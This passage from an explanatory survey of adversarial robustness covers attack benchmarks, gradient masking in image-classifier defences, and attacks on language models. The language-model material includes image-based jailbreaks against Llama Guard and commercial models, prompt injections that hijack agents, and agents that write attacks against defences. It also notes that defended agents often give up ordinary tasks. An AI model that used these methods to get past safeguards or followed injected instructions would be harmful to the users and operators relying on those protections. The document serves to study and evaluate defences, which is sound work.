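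For each attack, AttackBench plots the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget. It then combines these curves into one that shows the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's score, called its optimality, depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any budget. The combined curve is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so an attack can score 100% even if it misses perturbations that all the others miss too.

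σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently did best. This group includes attacks built on the ideas behind PGD and Carlini-Wagner, but neither original attack. APGD is PGD with automatically chosen step sizes. DDN, an L2 attack, minimises the size of the perturbation as Carlini-Wagner does, but without the slow search for the constant c. It shortens the perturbation after each success and lengthens it after each failure.

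Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than those between methods. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who used the weaker version would have overestimated the defence despite naming the right attack. Some other implementations crashed on certain inputs.

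### Finding out why an attack failed

Many libraries return the last point an attack reached, even if an earlier point was better. AttackBench avoids this error by recording the best perturbation from the whole run. Pintor and colleagues had listed such faults in 2022 and proposed six automatic indicators to detect them.

Another check, the first-order stationarity condition, measures whether an attack stopped too early. For an L∞ budget it is

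c = ε Σ|gᵢ| − Σ gᵢδᵢ

where δ is the final perturbation and g is the gradient there. The first term is the largest value that Σ gᵢδᵢ could have within the budget, so c is the further rise in the loss that the gradient still predicts. In the earlier two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, PGD ended at (0.025, 0.1), where the gradient is (0, 1) and c is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. FGSM ended at (0.1, 0.1), where the gradient is (−3, 1) and c is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it clearly had more to gain.

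Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that Li and colleagues used this measure in 2025 to show that TRADES masks gradients at some settings of the batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. However, the check fails when the gradient has rounded to zero, because c is then zero as well and an attack that never moved looks as if it had finished.

### Defences that passed the standard test

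Only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench have a best known accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack result. That is a good record for a fixed test, but the entry rules contribute to it, and many entries may never have been tested with an attack designed for them.

Two of the four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a finished network. The operation removes small variations in the network's internal features around their average values. This also removes the gradient for those variations, so the organisers attacked the networks with APGD and BPDA, which substitutes a smooth step on the backward pass. They did the same for a CIFAR-100 network, as the RobustBench table for that dataset records:

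| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to improve the network under AutoAttack but made it slightly worse under the adapted attack. AutoAttack's own warning did not flag any of the CIFAR-10 results. Bunzel still gives the uncorrected figure of 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result in July 2026. The 62.1% ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, so it may be too high for the same reason.

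The other two entries did trigger the warning. One was k-Winners-Take-All, and the other adds a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by following a differential equation, to a network with 66.6% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the combined network had 71.3% robust accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the original network and transferred to the combined one lowered this to 64.2%, so adding the layer had again reduced robustness.

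Some defences adapt at test time by adjusting the image or the network before each prediction. RobustBench excludes those that use an optimisation loop. In 2022 Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues tested a range of adaptive defences with attacks designed for each one. No defence significantly improved on the fixed network it was built on, and some weakened that network while making every prediction slower.

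Diffusion purification, a more recent example, adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the result. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Like PixelDefend, the defence is hard to differentiate through. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found two errors in earlier tests, which had used incorrect gradients and tried only one random purification per image. After they corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purifications. A second team reached the same conclusion with its own software.

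"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had the largest fall. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies the image from several of the network's layers, and combines the answers. Its robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-100 would have been higher than that of every network on RobustBench. Later that year Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr showed that the noise and the way of combining answers masked the gradients. They used standard adaptive attack methods to reduce its robust accuracy from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10.

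AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples on deterministic networks with working gradients. The logit margin is the difference between two logits, and if one is much more sensitive to the pixels, an attack mostly follows that logit's gradient. Talluri describes an attack that handles the two logits separately, which reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defences.

A good score also applies to only one distance metric and one perturbation budget. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose whichever worked best, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing.

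### How researchers tested defences in 2026

AutoAttack was routine by 2026, but researchers did not always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB, which it describes as much weaker than the other attacks, and tests only 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the test set. The paper estimates that these changes make its figures about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. At a robust accuracy of about 70%, a sample of this size gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so confirming small gains over other methods would require a larger test.

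*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack for its main results. Its method, an addition to an adversarially trained network, raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by five points under the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks combined. MeanSparse, another such addition, did well under AutoAttack, so results from standard attacks are weak evidence for a method of this kind.

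They are better evidence for Pan, whose November 2026 method changes how a network is trained and adds nothing to the finished classifier. Pan ran the complete AutoAttack and one further attack. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, as one would expect if the gradients were usable. The average robust accuracy was 50.5%.

Some defences now deliberately mislead attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for a classifier that outsiders can query but not inspect. The defence slightly changes the probabilities the classifier returns, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets one that points away from the true gradient. The most likely class never changes, so clean accuracy stays the same.

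This is gradient masking by design, which is legitimate if the robustness claim covers only attackers who rely on the returned probabilities. Javeri and colleagues make that restriction clear and include adaptive attacks in their tests. However, all the adversarial examples remain, and an attack that uses only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack, gets the same answers as it would from the undefended classifier.

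## Language models and attack-writing AI agents since 2023

Since 2023 much of the research on adversarial attacks has moved from classifiers to large language models, which write free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. In a jailbreak, an attacker gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) carries them out while working for someone else. Gradient-based attacks are easy to apply to these models when the input is an image but harder when it is text.

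### Attacks through images

Many language models accept images as well as text. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker who has the model's weights can compute an input gradient and run PGD just as on a classifier. The loss is the cross-entropy of the text the model should produce, summed over its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes).

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open models in this way, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs and untargeted PGD with 5 to 30 steps. The models answered the following shares of the questions correctly:

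| L∞ budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues concluded that Llama was more robust than LLaVA, because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by as much as 36. But Llama answered far fewer questions correctly before the attack. At 8/255 it lost 23% of those correct answers, compared with 10% for LLaVA. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how the researchers prepared the images and prompts.

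The attack was probably weak. Llama was more accurate at a budget of 128/255 than at 8/255, although a larger budget should never raise accuracy. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any other image, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from the wording of the question, but all these figures are best treated as loose upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

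Other attacks have achieved more with smaller changes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein controlled the captions written by another open model with perturbations of only 1/255. They also cite Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. PGD perturbations of 8/255 raised the model's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

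An attacker doesn't need the target model's weights. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and tested the resulting images on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or overlook prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The models applied their rules correctly to images they had misread, so training them to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

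Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the attacker needs the change to be faint, although critics of research on small perturbations had argued that real attackers have easier methods. Someone who asks a model about the altered photograph sees an ordinary picture and has no sign that the model is describing a different one.

### Why text is harder to attack and to test

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient gives the direction to move the embedding to raise the loss, but a small step in that direction usually doesn't reach the embedding of another token. The attacker has to switch to a token farther away, and the gradient may poorly predict how the loss changes over that distance.

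Suppose a token's embedding is a single number z, currently 0, and the loss is z − z². The slope at 0 is 1, so if the only two replacement tokens have embeddings of 0.5 and 2, the predicted rise in loss is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The first actually raises the loss by 0.25 and the second lowers it by 2, so an attacker who relied on the gradient would choose the wrong token. PGD could change a pixel by a short step and compute a new gradient, but tokens can only be replaced whole, so the attacker can only use the gradient to find candidate replacements and then has to test them.

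Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. But size alone cannot explain why the search is difficult, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images within the standard CIFAR-10 budget. Gradients are a good guide for searching those images but a poor one for searching texts.

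As a result, automatic attacks in early 2025 often failed even on undefended language models, and skilled people still did better. With image classifiers, evaluators can check a test by letting the attack change the image without limit. If the attack still fails, the test is faulty. This check doesn't work for language models, because attackers can usually write anything they like and their automatic attacks can still fail. Evaluators therefore can't use it to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was poor.

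The missing limit also makes defences hard to compare. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the old budget of 8/255 with current practice, in which almost any input counts as a valid attack if it leads to harmful output. The monetary cost of an attack might replace ε. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated cost of reliably getting past their safeguards, which differed more than a hundredfold among the four leading models it covers. Like the distance found by a Carlini-Wagner attack, this cost is only an upper bound, because someone may find a cheaper attack.

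Success is harder to recognise too. Anyone can check whether a classifier called a cat a dog, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and even non-expert humans struggle to tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list three problems with this:

- The judge may count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless.
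- An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that a successful attack looks like a failure.
- A defence may filter answers with a model similar to the judge. It then gets a nearly perfect score, even if both miss the same harmful answers.

A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure, so a test also has to check that the model is still useful. This is difficult because people use language models for almost anything. Developers may also change a commercial model without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

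Schwinn and colleagues propose studying simpler problems with clear answers. Researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack finds that input. They would know in advance that a successful attack exists. Zimmermann and colleagues designed tests for image classifiers with the same property by planting adversarial examples.

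Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objection that progress on such simple problems may not protect real systems, just as robustness to small pixel changes does not protect a classifier from stickers or bad weather. They also acknowledge that defenders of language models have a new option, which is to filter requests and answers by their meaning. Such filters have shown strong results, whereas detectors for faint changes to images mostly failed. I expect simple problems to help most with measuring attacks and least with deciding whether a product is safe.

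### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, and searching for harmful prompts token by token is too slow for this. Two methods from 2024, CAT and CAPO, avoid the search by perturbing the embeddings directly. Each embedding can move to any nearby point, whether or not a token lies there, so the attack can follow gradients as PGD does on pixels. The model then learns to refuse the harmful request despite the perturbation.

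It is not obvious why this should help against real text, since another token may lie well outside the permitted distance and most points inside it correspond to no text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation, with a proof for simplified models that solve linear regression problems. The proof gives an upper bound on the harm from adversarial additions to the input, and this bound falls as the training perturbations grow. Real language models are much more complicated, so the proof makes the effect plausible but does not guarantee it.

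*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, which adds some attacks on real tokens at a similar computing cost. Results from February 2026 in Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on Adversarial Robustness Prompts*, an online table of benchmark scores, show how much depends on the test. The figures are attack success rates on the open model Qwen2.5-14B:

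| Training | GCG, a gradient-guided text attack | Inpainting attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% |
| CAT | 9% | 92% |
| MixAT | 5% | 75% |
| DAT, a newer method | 5% | 14% |

CAT, MixAT and DAT protect almost equally well against GCG but differ clearly against the inpainting attack, where CAT gives very little protection. Testing only with GCG would have missed this difference. Networks trained on FGSM examples had failed in much the same way, resisting FGSM but not stronger attacks.

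### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more prompt injections had turned out easier to hijack than agents trained on fewer. The finding comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers collect attacks before training a model to resist them.

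Two automatic attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were tested against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attack-writing model, rewarding it whenever an injection works. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection and repeated the procedure with a second model, Llama-8B. They used two training methods. In supervised training, the model imitates correct actions recorded without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it acts for itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. They tested each copy on 40 new tasks with three attacks that it had not met in training. The table shows how often the most successful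 of the three hijacked the agent:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks out of 40. In the third, 19 tasks were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller. That gap is about 1.9 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it could also be chance. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, since Zorz notes that simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection does not guarantee a better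 defence, but they only weakly suggest that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith both found a few strategies and repeated them in different words. The tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording. To test their suspicion, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, and grouped the descriptions into a small set of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained injections from an unrelated attack. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early, although both tools kept adding injections.

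PIPETTE, a system developed by He and colleagues, gives the attack-writing model an extra reward for a working injection that the known strategies do not explain. Its score reached about 0.60. Attacks that revised their injections over about 250 attempts hijacked the PIPETTE-trained agents on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The researchers used only gradient-free attacks, so an attacker with access to the weights might do better.

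Training an agent to resist attacks can also make it less useful. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after supervised training, so its hijacking rates may be low partly because it often gives up. Refusing is a reasonable response to a jailbreak, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to read the rest of the email and finish the task. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before training and 65.0% after.

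### Adaptive tests for agents

Tests of agent defences have often relied on fixed attacks, repeating an earlier mistake in image classification. *AutoDojo* (2026) instead automatically rewrites injections in response to the defence being tested. It tests ten defences on five models and finds that fixed attacks often make defences look stronger than they are, and that many defences are either insecure or make the agent much less useful. It also cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which well-resourced attackers who knew the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

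Training against an attacker that keeps changing seems to help agents resist attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trains attacker and defender together. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded on 8.1% of attempts against the resulting agent, compared with 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other defences tested. CoDeL's agent had not seen these attacks in training, but it had trained on the simulated tasks that AutoDojo builds on.

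An automatic adaptive attack can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo on another model and found it hardly more successful than the original fixed attacks. The paper rightly left this result out of its main tests because the attack put so little pressure on the defence. The label "adaptive" is therefore little evidence of an attack's strength.

### AutoAdvExBench

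In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design each adaptive attack by hand. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could design these attacks instead. The researchers returned to defences for image classifiers, where success is easy to measure without a judge.

They started from 612,495 papers, almost everything posted on the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 possible defences. The team then selected by hand 211 that had public code and differed from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 46 papers with 51 implementations.

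The team added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course. These are also published defences, but the course's designers rewrote them to be short and easy to analyse. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from the defences themselves and how much from messy research code.

For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It must return altered versions of the images within that budget. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built a special agent that works through four steps:

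1. Run the defended classifier on an image and get its output.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It mostly failed at the problems that human attackers had worked on in 2018. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. The agent never found the right correction for a defence with obfuscated gradients of this kind.

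No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence, or a published attack on that defence, did not help.

The July 2025 conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added a newer model and an ensemble, which combines several agents:

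| Agent | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The best March 2025 results on real defences (21% broken) and on exercises (75%) came from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Testing only on the easy exercises would therefore have missed most of the progress between the two models.

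A perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this benchmark, because a few of the defences may be sound. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD adversarial training, kept slightly more than half its clean accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking one implementation does not show whether the defence works at its best settings.

All these models are several generations old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the public log of the runs, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published scores therefore almost certainly understate what agents could do in December 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. It proposes turning some robustness benchmarks into research environments where agents keep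 searching for stronger attacks.

### What cheap attacks change for defenders

The agents in the March 2025 tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, designers can have an agent attack their defence before they publish it, and reviewers can ask to see the result. Schwinn and colleagues had feared that few outsiders would re-test defences for language models because the work takes a lot of time and computing power. Cheap agents reduce at least the labour, and they could also take over the slow work of rebuilding other people's code.

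How much an agent's failed attack reveals about a defence still depends on how strong the agent is. Suppose again that one in five new defences is robust. If the agents break 37% of the non-robust ones, a defence that survives them has a 28% chance of being robust, up from 20%. If they break 87%, the chance is 66%. Designers who report that an agent found nothing should also report how often it breaks defences known to be weak, preferably in real research code.

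Attackers can also pay for attack-writing agents. A safeguard that costs thousands of dollars to defeat today may cost much less to defeat once agents improve, even if the safeguard stays the same. Any ranking of safeguards by the cost of defeating them therefore needs regular updates, whereas an L∞ budget means the same thing whatever tools attackers have.

Agents can write defences as well. *CAITLYN* (2026) has agents write rules that block prompt injections. When an attacker could read the rules, 38 of 113 previously blocked injections got through, and another round of rule-writing closed the gaps. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write both attacks and defences for a simulated car and a humanoid robot. Over eight rounds, the defending agents found repairs that worked against particular attacks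 but did not achieve lasting robustness.

Fast repairs are useful for a service that can update its defences every day, if someone notices the attack before it does serious harm. They are much less useful for a model whose weights are public, because its developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
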